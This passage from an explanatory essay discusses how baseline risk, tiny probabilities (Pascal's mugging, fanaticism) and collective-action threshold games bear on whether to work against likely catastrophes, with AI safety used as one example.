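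But Porat and Tabbach think the operation is worth only $100,000 to society, or 10% of the $1 million value he places on life itself, because other people will enjoy his money if he dies. Porat and Tabbach suggest that he could sell his estate to a "reverse insurer", who would inherit everything if he died and pay him if he lived. At 40% survival, a fair contract would give him an extra $6 million if he lived, making his prospects worth 40% × $11 million, or $4.4 million. If he spent *c* million on the operation, his prospects would be worth $4.5 million minus *c* million. With the contract, he would therefore pay at most $100,000 for the operation, which is also the most society should pay.

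### Insurance and heirs

In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Breyer and Felder (2005) object that the dead-anyway effect depends on people being unable to insure. Someone with no heirs could use her savings to buy an *annuity*, an income that lasts as long as she lives. A fairly priced annuity costs less for a person who is likely to die, because the insurer will probably pay out less. She leaves no unused money behind, so the dead-anyway effect disappears.

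She may still pay more to reduce a higher risk, but for a different reason. Annuities are cheaper when her risk is higher, which makes her richer if she survives, so each dollar matters less to her. If every dollar is equally valuable to her, as it is to Porat and Tabbach's patient, the baseline risk makes no difference. Suppose instead that the value of life grows with the square root of consumption and she has no other income. With survival chance *s* and savings *V*, the annuity gives her *V* ÷ *s* if she lives, so the expected value of her life is *s* × √(*V* ÷ *s*), or √(*sV*). A 1% relative increase in her chance of survival is therefore worth 1% of her savings. One extra percentage point is a 10% relative increase when her chance of survival is 10%, but only about a 1% increase when it is near 100%, so it is worth about ten times as much to her at a 90% risk of death as at a risk near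 zero.

Heirs can reverse the effect. A parent may support a family on a good salary but have few savings and be unable to buy life insurance. If the parent dies, the salary stops and the savings become more valuable to the children. A higher risk of death then makes the parent less willing to spend money on reducing it, as in the last row of the table. Breyer and Felder call this the *constrained-bequest effect*.

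### Why bother, if something else will kill you?

So far, *p* has been the total risk of death. People usually pay to reduce one of several dangers, and the others can make paying seem pointless. In *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) find that other fatal risks lower what a person should pay to reduce a particular one, under reasonable assumptions about how people value money for themselves and their heirs. This effect can be substantial when the other risks are large, but is negligible when they are small. In *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, DeShazo and Cameron call it a "why bother" effect.

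Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying from heart disease and can pay for a vaccine against an unrelated infection. Lowering the infection risk by one percentage point lowers her total risk of death by only half a point. If a dollar is worth as much to her heirs as to her, she should be willing to pay half as much as she would with a healthy heart.

If money is worthless after her death, heart disease halves both the average cost of paying and the benefit, so she should pay the same as before. Alberini, Rheinberger and Ščasný, in *All Cancers Are not Created Equal*, find the same in their model: the chance of dying from other causes drops out of the calculation when people put no value on money after death. This is also why the number of bullets you can't remove makes no difference in the gun with a trillion chambers.

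The dead-anyway effect is consistent with the unchanged price of the vaccine. The patient pays the same for each point of *infection* risk removed, but removing that point lowers her *total* risk by only half a point, so she pays twice as much per point of total risk.

### What people say they would pay

*Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction* (Gerking, Adamowicz and colleagues, 2017) analysed an online survey of 2,211 American parents. Each parent estimated the chance of getting heart disease before age 75, first for themselves and then for one of their children, by colouring squares on a grid of 100. The researchers told them the average risk and how factors such as smoking and diet affected it, and let them revise their answers. The average final estimate was 34% for the parents and 24% for the children.

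The researchers then described an imaginary yearly vaccine, priced between $10 and $160. The vaccine for parents removed either 10% or 70% of their own risk. About 30% of parents would have bought the weaker version and 48% the stronger one. On average, parents would have paid about $2.30 a year for each 1% of their own risk that the vaccine removed, whether that risk was high or low.

A one-point reduction removes a larger share of a low risk than of a high one, so parents at low risk would have paid more for it. By this estimate, lowering heart disease risk by one percentage point was worth about $23 a year to parents with a 10% risk and less than $5 to those with a 50% risk. Another estimate, which let the amount differ between risk groups, gave $14.20 for the lowest-risk group and $2.64 for the highest.

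These results are the opposite of what the dead-anyway effect predicts, but the survey was about illness, and people with heart disease still need money, perhaps even more than healthy people do. The survey's design could also have contributed to the pattern. For the same price, the vaccine removed five times as many percentage points from a 50% risk as from a 10% risk. If parents paid attention mainly to the percentage of the risk removed, each point would seem less valuable at high risk, even though the survey also showed them the change on the grid.

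In 2019, Alberini and colleagues surveyed Czech adults aged 45 to 60 about cancer, and analysed answers from 1,018 of them. They told all respondents that they had a 25 in 1,000 chance of getting cancer over the next five years, and asked whether they would pay various amounts to lower it by 2, 3 or 5 in 1,000. They told one group that 60% of cancer patients survive for five years, and the other group that 75% do.

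| | Told that 60% survive | Told that 75% survive |
|---|---|---|
| Value of preventing one case of cancer | €400,000 | €229,000 |
| Yearly death rate among patients | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Value of preventing one death from cancer | about €4.1 million | about €4.1 million |

People would have paid about 1.75 times as much to avoid the deadlier cancer, which is close to the ratio of the death rates. They seem to have valued a given reduction in the risk of death equally in both groups. But the risk of dying from cancer was only about 5 in 10,000 a year in one group and 3 in 10,000 in the other. At those levels, the dead-anyway effect would change what people pay by about 0.02%, which is too small for any survey to detect.

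DeShazo and Cameron asked more than 1,600 people about programmes to prevent eleven major health threats. People who thought they were at high risk of illnesses other than the one a programme targeted wanted that programme less, as the why-bother effect predicts. Those who had already had the targeted illness could want the programme more than three times as much, perhaps because they expected the illness to return or knew how bad it was.

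Of the earlier studies that Gerking and colleagues list, four found that people pay less to reduce a risk when it is higher, three found that they pay more and two found no difference. Porat and Tabbach mention evidence that medical spending is much higher near death, as the dead-anyway effect would predict, but patients often don't pay those bills themselves. The tenfold figure for a 90% risk comes from the theory, and these studies neither confirm nor refute it.

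### When everyone faces the same danger

In the roulette puzzle, people imagine that their money disappears when they die. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, this is nearly true. Nobody would be left to inherit or enjoy the wealth that Porat and Tabbach's patient leaves behind, so a reverse insurer couldn't help either. The dead-anyway effect then applies to society as a whole, because resources saved for later are worth something only if people survive.

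That lowers the opportunity cost of trying to prevent the catastrophe, by an amount that depends on how the resources would otherwise be used. Suppose there is a 90% chance that everyone will die in ten years. A government could pay for prevention by cancelling a railway that would open in 20 years, or by cutting pain relief for patients this year. There is only a 10% chance that anyone will be alive to use the railway, so cancelling it loses a tenth of its usual value on average. Cutting pain relief loses all of its usual value, because the patients would have benefited before the catastrophe. Money for prevention should therefore come first from projects that would bring benefits only after the danger has passed.

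This can reverse the conclusion that effort achieves too little when survival is very unlikely. The table assumes that an effort adds 0.1 to the log odds of survival. The last two columns show the largest sacrifice worth making for that effort, as a percentage of the value of everything survivors would have after the danger. The third column assumes that the sacrificed resources would otherwise benefit only survivors, while the fourth assumes that half of their benefit would come before the catastrophe.

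| Survival chance without the effort | Points added | Largest worthwhile sacrifice, if all the benefit comes later | Largest worthwhile sacrifice, if half comes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.4% | 0.2% |

The effort adds far fewer percentage points to the chance of survival when that chance is 1% than when it is 50%. But if the resources would otherwise benefit only survivors, the effort justifies about twice as much sacrifice at 1%, because people will almost certainly not live to use what they gave up. If half the benefit would come before the catastrophe, the effort justifies only about a sixteenth as much sacrifice at 1% as at 50%. Someone who thinks that everyone will probably die soon therefore has a strong reason to divert long-term investment into prevention, but a much weaker reason to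 give up what makes the remaining years worth living.

A low opportunity cost doesn't justify spending everything on an effort that makes little difference. As in the case of the gun with a trillion chambers, people might survive anyway and then have to live without what they gave up.

The argument also depends on the catastrophe killing everyone. If a nuclear war left a tenth of the population alive, stored food and tools could be worth far more to the survivors than they are to people now. Society would then be like the parent with few savings, and a higher risk of war would be a reason to put more aside.

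## Very small chances of preventing a very large loss

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it has a high expected value. Lowering a risk by one part in a trillion would be worthwhile if enough lives were at stake, which seems to justify working on risks that are almost impossible to control. Many people distrust this reasoning, partly because a swindler could also use it.

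### Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a trade instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep such a promise, however extravagant. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain from accepting is

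(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal always maximizes expected value, so he hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his version, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, so the victim pays to prevent a loss.

One reply is that larger promises are harder to believe. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, no promise is large enough to justify handing over the wallet. Pascal's mistake is then to give every promise the same probability. Another reply is that some other being might be just as likely to reward people who keep their wallets, so the two chances would cancel.

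These replies may work against muggers, but some versions of the problem don't involve magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a man in a pub asks for a pint and bases his argument on plausible facts about humanity's long future and on the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### God's coin

A thought experiment from April 2026 shows why work on AI safety could be a Pascal's mugging even if an AI catastrophe is quite likely. Critics sometimes call the work a Pascal's mugging, and some of its defenders answer that a catastrophe is too likely for that to be true.

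Suppose that at the end of time, God will flip a fair coin, and everyone will go to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger says he will make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying. He replies that this can't be a Pascal's mugging, because there is a 50% chance of the outcome he is offering to prevent.

His reply gives you no reason to pay. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. Paying him changes the outcome only if he is both truthful and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so it makes a difference of 1 in 20 quadrillion. Even if hell were 99% likely, the difference would be only about 1 in 10 quadrillion. A high baseline risk makes it possible for an action to reduce the risk a lot, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

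The thought experiment's author still believes that one person's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is high enough to justify the work, because the outcome is undecided and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who matter most. But these reasons are compatible with very different probabilities. If influence has to pass through four people and each has a one in ten chance of passing it on, it reaches the decision-maker one time in 10,000, or one time in 100 million if each has a one in 100 chance. It must then change what the decision-maker does, and that change has to prevent the catastrophe.

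We can also estimate one person's chance from the total effort. In the earlier example, the world was going to spend 1,000 person-years on a problem of unknown difficulty. One more person-year has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being decisive, or 1 in 90,000 if there is a 90% chance that no amount of effort is enough. Both chances are small, but they are more than 100 billion times as large as the chance that the mugger keeps his promise.

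One reader objected that the stranger can only help or do nothing, while people who work on AI safety might cause the disaster they want to prevent. The reader added that many of them believe some respected projects in the field increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. The author agreed that this counts against the work. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 1 in 12,000 chance of causing it lowers the net risk by only 1 in 60,000.

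### Reckless and timid theories

Perhaps the mistake is in the rule Pascal follows. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that replacing that rule is harder than it seems.

Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years. You accept, and he offers a 99.8% chance of a hundred years. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and you die that night.

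If every exchange is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, then the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unwelcome properties.

- A *reckless* theory prefers the last ticket. It gives up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of something sufficiently larger.
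- A *timid* theory refuses one of the exchanges. At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

The same choice arises with losses. If you rank gambles by expected value, you can avoid recklessness about losses only by setting a limit on how bad an outcome can be. But when a catastrophe is already close to that limit, doubling the number of victims hardly makes it worse. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible, because extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there are already many of them.

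Anyone who uses recklessness to support work on a near danger should worry that it can also justify neglecting that danger. Under weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2022) gives an example in which $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or pay for research into a way of running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it might allow infinitely many happy lives. Under a reckless theory, we should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. We should also choose it over preventing a nuclear war next year, if the war would cause only a finite loss.

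### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts that conclusion. He uses the word *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a modest good for certain, and argues that rejecting this view has worse consequences than accepting it.

One of his arguments concerns events that nobody can affect. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simplified version, shown here with invented numbers. You can either save one person for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,001. On a distant planet, rescuers will save between 0 and 1,000 people whatever you do. There is a 0.1% chance that they will save nobody and a 0.0999% chance of each other number. Your gamble happens to succeed if they save nobody and fail otherwise. The table shows the probability of each total number of people saved in the two places together.

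| Total number of people saved | If you save one for certain | If you take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0999% |
| Each number from 2 to 1,000 | 0.0999% | 0.0999% |
| 1,001 | 0.0999% | 0.1% |

Taking the gamble makes the lowest total less likely and the highest more likely, and doesn't change the chance of any total in between. So anyone who cares about the total should take it. But you can't affect the planet, so it seems irrelevant to your choice. If it is irrelevant, you should take the gamble even if the planet doesn't exist. With a wider range of possible numbers, the same reasoning applies to a chance of one in a trillion.

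Wilkinson's own version relies on uncertainty about how well life went in ancient Egypt. He adds that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble while unsure about the past, even though they know they would stop preferring it after doing historical research, whatever the research revealed. He considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

But the principles behind these arguments are also open to doubt. Kosonen uses Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) to show that some of these principles contradict each other when a gamble has infinitely many possible results.

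Fanatics can also lose money for nothing. Suppose a gamble's possible prizes are all finite but grow so fast that its expected value is infinite. A fanatic prefers such a gamble to any prize it could pay. So whatever she wins, she would pay $100 to exchange it for a slightly worse gamble of the same kind. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although she could refuse it later for free. Kosonen concludes that the debate remains unresolved.

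### Monton's proposal to ignore small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. He argues that people who maximize expected utility can have a high probability of needlessly ending up poor and close to death. According to Wilkinson, Monton also argues that maximizing works well only over a series of bets long enough for good and bad luck to average out. Nobody lives long enough for that to happen with bets on tiny chances.

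Wilkinson grants that this argument has some force for choices about one's own life. But he points out that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people. If enough of them take improbable bets, some of the bets will succeed.

A story in Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), shows when this reply fails. Satan offers to create an enormous number of happy planets if a coin lands heads, and to torture everyone on Earth for fifty years if it lands tails. He will repeat the offer up to 20 million times. But the coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in all the flips is one in a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The prize is so large that accepting every offer maximizes expected value, even though it would almost certainly lead to a billion years of torture.

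Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that ignoring small chances makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If they ignore chances below 1 in a million, they will see no value in reducing the risk of a nuclear accident from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 2 billion.

Which possibilities the rule ignores also depends on how one describes them. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off. The post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests adding up similar possibilities before deciding what to ignore.

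In God's coin, you have a 50% chance of hell if you keep your wallet and a very slightly lower chance if you pay. Neither heaven nor hell is improbable, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes ignores nothing here, and you still give the stranger your wallet. To refuse him, you have to ignore the improbable state of the world in which he is truthful. Kosonen calls this state discounting. Someone deciding whether to work on a catastrophe with a 90% baseline risk is in a similar position, because survival and catastrophe are both fairly likely whatever they do. A rule that ignores small probabilities gives them a reason not to work on it only if it ignores the unlikely cases in which their work changes the outcome.

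### When everyone ignores the same chance

Ignoring very small chances can be disastrous when many people do it. Suppose a plague will kill a billion people unless somebody finds the one compound, out of 100 million, that cures it. A hundred million people could each spend a day testing a different compound, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of finding the cure. If they all ignore chances that small, nobody tests anything and a billion people die.

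If they divide the compounds between them, they are certain to find the cure. Even if each person picks a compound at random, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 63%

When they divide the compounds, each test saves ten lives in expectation, although all but one of the testers will find nothing.

Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, argued that ignoring tiny probabilities leads to the false conclusion that people have no reason to vote or contribute to public goods. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make 300 million people better off by an average of $100 each. The vote then has an expected value to the country of $300.

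The comparison with voting has limits. Even a vote that doesn't decide who wins can help to keep democracy going, or influence policy by changing the size of a majority. Voting also takes about an hour, while work to prevent a catastrophe may take a whole career. And we know that votes together decide an election, but we may not know whether any amount of effort can stop a risk that seems almost impossible to control.

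In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. According to a *Summary* of that paper, one reason is that people together have more than a negligible chance of preventing extinction, even if each individual's chance is negligible. Its example is spending $1 billion on AI safety, which would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000.

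If the effect is proportional to spending, a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the full $1 billion would save 80,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $12,500. Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate that malaria nets prevented a child's death for every $3,710 donated. So if the minimum figure is right and we count only people alive today, the nets do more good. We can then object to the $10,000 donation on grounds of opportunity cost, without ignoring small chances.

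Some critics reply that what a group could achieve is irrelevant to an individual, because nobody can choose for everyone else. This reply is weaker when one person makes all the choices. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt as a policy against a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. Spread over 50,000 trips, that risk is about 1 in 5 million per trip, so a driver who ignored such small chances on each trip would never wear a seatbelt.

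The reply is also weak in the plague example, because each test has the same chance of finding the cure whether or not anyone else takes part. The reply matters more when a project fails unless enough people join. Doing your part doesn't always maximize expected value. Brian Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that expected value calculations can't settle some collective problems, because the possible outcomes involve infinities.

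### Which risks these doubts apply to

It helps to ask what would happen if everyone who could make the same effort did. In the plague example, a 1 in 100 million chance becomes a certainty. In the mugger example, even if all eight billion people on Earth met such a mugger and paid, the chance that any of them received the happy days would still be less than 1 in a million, assuming their chances were independent. They probably aren't, because if this kind of magic doesn't exist, nobody would receive the happy days.

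So work on a catastrophe isn't a Pascal's mugging just because each person's contribution is small. In the example with a 90% chance that no effort is enough, 1,000 person-years of work still have a 2.5% chance of preventing the catastrophe. That chance is too large to round down to zero, though someone may still have better things to do than join an effort that will probably fail.

The doubts do apply when the whole effort depends on something that is almost certainly false. Suppose people could deflect an asteroid only by using an unknown law of physics, and the chance that one exists is one in a trillion. Hiring a million physicists can't raise the chance of success above one in a trillion, because none of them can succeed unless the law exists. Only a vast loss could justify the expense, and a cautious person can reasonably refuse to pay for the search.

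Placing a real danger in either group requires evidence. Being unable to rule out success doesn't show that its probability is one in a trillion rather than one in a trillion trillion, and when the stakes are vast, that difference can determine whether the effort is worthwhile. But calling an effort hopeless in this sense is also an extremely confident claim. The failure of a few approaches might support a 90% or 99% chance that a danger is uncontrollable, but not a 99.9999999999% chance.

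It also matters whose lives are counted in the loss. Suppose the best alternative use of an effort would save 100 lives, and the catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive. The effort is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 1 in 80 million, which is similar to the chance of deciding the election in the voting example. If the catastrophe would also prevent the existence of a million times as many future people, and their lives count equally, the required reduction falls to about 1 in 80 trillion. An argument for working on a near-uncontrollable risk is therefore closest to Pascal's mugging when it depends on counting those future lives and even everyone's combined effort would almost certainly fail.

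## When success depends on what other people do and expect

Some dangers look hopeless only because nobody expects anyone else to help. If stopping a danger takes many people, each may decide that joining is pointless. The effort then fails as they expected, because nobody joined, though it would have worked if they had expected it to.

### The threshold game

Suppose ten neighbours live below a weak dam, and six of them could repair it in a day. Each person who works loses 1 point. If the dam is made safe, each of the ten gains 5 points, including those who stayed at home.

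This game has two stable outcomes, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call them Nash equilibria.

- *Nobody works.* A single volunteer would lose 1 point and the dam would still burst.
- *Exactly six people work.* Each worker ends up with 5 − 1 = 4 points. Anyone who left would save 1 point and lose 5, because five people can't finish the repair. The four at home already have their 5 points and would gain nothing by joining.

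No other number of workers is stable. If fewer than six work, their effort achieves nothing, and if more than six work, any one of them could go home without affecting the repair.

Now suppose the dam will certainly burst without a repair, and a repair has only a chance *q* of holding. Each of the six workers then gains 5*q* − 1 on average, so working is better than leaving only if *q* is above 20%. The table compares three dams. If nobody works, everyone gains 0.

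| Chance that the repair holds | Each worker gains | Each person at home gains | All ten gain together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 39 |
| 15% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5% | −0.75 | 0.25 | −3.5 |

At 5%, the pessimists are right. Six people would give up 6 points to gain the group 2.5, so persuading them to try would leave the group worse off. At 90%, pessimism is self-fulfilling, because the plan's only flaw is that nobody expects the others to take part.

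The 15% dam is worth repairing for the group but not for the workers. If all ten people shared the cost, each would pay 0.6 points, and everyone would gain as long as *q* was above 12%. When *q* is between 12% and 20%, people therefore need a way to share the cost, such as a tax, because confidence in each other isn't enough.

If nobody turns up, all three dams burst. An outsider who sees only the flood can't tell whether the neighbours were right that the dam couldn't be saved, or right only that the others wouldn't come to help. For the same reason, a long record of failure is weak evidence that a danger is uncontrollable if people never made a joint effort to control it.

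### How much confidence people need

When the neighbours can't agree in advance who will work, each has to guess what the others will do. One person's work matters only if exactly five of the other nine also work. If each of the nine works with probability *p*, independently, the chance of that is

126 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁴

where 126 is the number of ways to choose five people from nine. The table assumes that a repair is certain to hold.

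| Chance that each other person works | Chance that your work is decisive | Average value of your work to you |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 0.08 |
| 30% | 7.4% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 24.6% | 1.23 |
| 60% | 25.1% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 6.6% | 0.33 |

Since you lose 1 point by working for a day, it is worth doing only if you think each other person has between about a 44% and a 67% chance of working. If everyone's estimate is 30%, nobody works. Given what they believe about their neighbours, they have correctly weighed the 7.4% chance that their own work would make the difference, rather than ignoring it because it is small. Too much confidence has the same result, since at 80% each person leaves the job to the others.

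Caring about the neighbours reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Someone who counts all ten people's benefits equally values the work ten times as highly, so they would work at an estimate of 30%. At 20%, their work would be worth only 0.83 points, so they would stay at home too.

Without an agreement on who will work, one person's chance of being decisive never exceeds 26%, so a self-interested person won't work unless the repair has at least a 77% chance of holding. If the neighbours choose the six workers in advance, a 20% chance of holding is enough. A danger that is hard to reduce may therefore justify a joint effort when it would not justify separate efforts, even without the increasing returns described earlier.

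The neighbours could also sign a pledge that takes effect only if at least six people sign. Those who sign then lose nothing if too few others do. Even someone who thinks each neighbour has only a 30% chance of signing would gain about 0.27 points on average by signing, but would lose 0.63 by turning up without the pledge. This works only if people can wait for the signatures before starting work.

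### Experiments with a known target

Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran a similar game with real money in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which used the same game as a baseline, each member of a group of six started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the members kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

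Each player's fair share was €20, which left €20 to take home. The table compares the €20 left over with what players would take home on average if nobody contributed.

| Chance of losing savings | If everyone pays a fair share | If nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the players were better off saving their money, and at 50% saving it made no difference on average. Failure was an expensive mistake only at 90%, where half the groups failed.

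A higher risk made people try harder, as those who argue from urgency would hope. But the players knew that reaching the target would remove the risk completely. The experiment raised the baseline risk without making the danger harder to control, so it can't show how people respond to a danger that seems both very likely and nearly unstoppable.

*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) reports a 30-day version with 286 people in Spain. Every day, each player received 100 points and joined a new group of six, which had to raise 300. Groups reached the target 75% of the time when missing it carried a 90% risk of losing the day's points, and 48% of the time when the risk was 60%. Average contributions differed much less, at 52 and 48 points, but the difference mattered because each player's fair share of the target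 was 50.

The researchers also asked players how much they would give if most of their group behaved and thought in certain ways, and they paid players according to their choices. The table shows the average answers.

| | Most others think people should give less than 50 | Most others think people should give at least 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most others give less than 50 | 33.9 | 48.7 |
| Most others give at least 50 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

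Six average players would raise about 203 points and miss the target if they had the lowest expectations, but would raise about 310 and reach it if they had the highest. Either way, the result would confirm what they expected.

Many players respond differently from the average. Szekely and colleagues classed 37% of players as unaffected by what they expected of others, while about a quarter gave less when they expected others to give more. Encouraging news about other people's efforts gives that quarter a reason to do less.

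In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 293 new players in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The link between expectations and contributions generally held. The pandemic hardly changed how much people gave, although many earlier studies had suggested that disasters make people more cooperative.

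Other risks don't necessarily discourage people either. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, groups gave almost exactly the same amount, just over the 120 tokens they needed, whether or not they faced an additional background risk.

Groups are most likely to give up when they have fallen behind. In the game described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell each other how they felt and how they thought things would go. This helped cooperative players persist when their group was behind, but had no effect on players who were determined to let others contribute. This may mean that climate negotiators should make better use of people who are already willing to cooperate and spend less time persuading sceptics.

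### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the dam example, everyone knows that six workers are needed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know the target. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and let each student buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

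Some groups knew they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

| Group averages, in chips | Target known | Target unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed total | 152 | 166 |
| Total pledged | 147 | 158 |
| Total bought | 151 | 77 |
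| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the target promised more than those who did, but bought half as much. In another 20 groups, making the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, made little difference. All ten groups with a known target avoided the loss, and all ten with an unknown target suffered it.

The prices explain the collapse. With a known target of 150, each person's fair share is ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 in total. If the others have bought 135 chips, someone who buys none saves €6 but loses €15, plus €0.75 in payments from the missing chips. Buying is clearly better, so the group only needs to agree on a plan.

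When the target is unknown, each chip after the first hundred lowers the risk by one percentage point. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and returns 20 cents, 15 in avoided losses and 5 in payments. Every other member also gains 20 cents, so the chip is worth €2 to the group of ten. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because all ten would gain if everyone bought their share, but each does better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

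We saw earlier that uncertainty about a problem's difficulty is a reason to think a little extra work would have some value. That is also true here, but nine tenths of the value goes to other people. An unknown target therefore discourages people who think mainly of their own losses, but it should matter much less to someone who counts everyone's losses.

A known target leaves a group vulnerable in a different way, because a plan in which everyone gives just enough fails if anyone gives less. In both of the groups that knew the target and still failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

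Uncertainty also did harm in later experiments, but how much varied. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg in which no group avoided the loss when members knew only that the target lay between 140 and 160 chips. Even with a range of 145 to 155, only 40% of groups succeeded, compared with 80% when they knew the exact figure.

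In Hurlstone and colleagues' own experiment, 240 people in Australia played over ten rounds and could see what everyone had given. When they knew the target was $120, 90% of groups raised that much. When the target could be anything from $0 to $240, 30% raised $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the target was between $108 and $132, and 70% of those raised $120. This apparently large improvement could be due to chance, because there were only ten groups in each condition.

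The same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, then set a harder target in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They gave 750 people 40 tokens each and put them in groups of five. Players in groups that missed the target lost 90% of what they had left. The table shows how many groups raised the stated amount.

| | Target known exactly | Target up to 50 tokens higher or lower |
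|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100% | 80% |
| 150 tokens | 64% | 28% |

Even when the players knew exactly what they had to do, more than a third of groups missed the harder target of 150 tokens. Paying a fair share of a 100-token target leaves each player with 20 tokens, while paying nothing leaves them with 4 after the loss. With the 150-token target, a fair share leaves only 10. When a group has to sacrifice more to avert a disaster, each member gains less from success, so it takes less doubt about the others to make them stop contributing.

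Some groups started with an uncertain target of about 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was really about 150. They gave much more after the warning, but only 28% to 36% of them raised 150, which was not clearly better than groups that had faced an uncertain target of 150 from the start. The increase came too late to make up for five rounds of smaller contributions.

### What fatalistic and frightening messages do

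Outside the laboratory, people form their expectations partly from warnings and forecasts. Using two surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, Mayer and Smith (2019) found in *Unstoppable climate change?* that people who thought climate change was dangerous were more likely to change their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. People who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either, and this belief seemed to hold back even those who were worried.

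These two beliefs, one about the baseline risk and the other about controllability, have opposite effects, and a gloomy forecast can easily combine them. But a survey can't show that fatalism causes inaction, because someone who doesn't want to give up flying has a motive to decide that giving it up would be useless.

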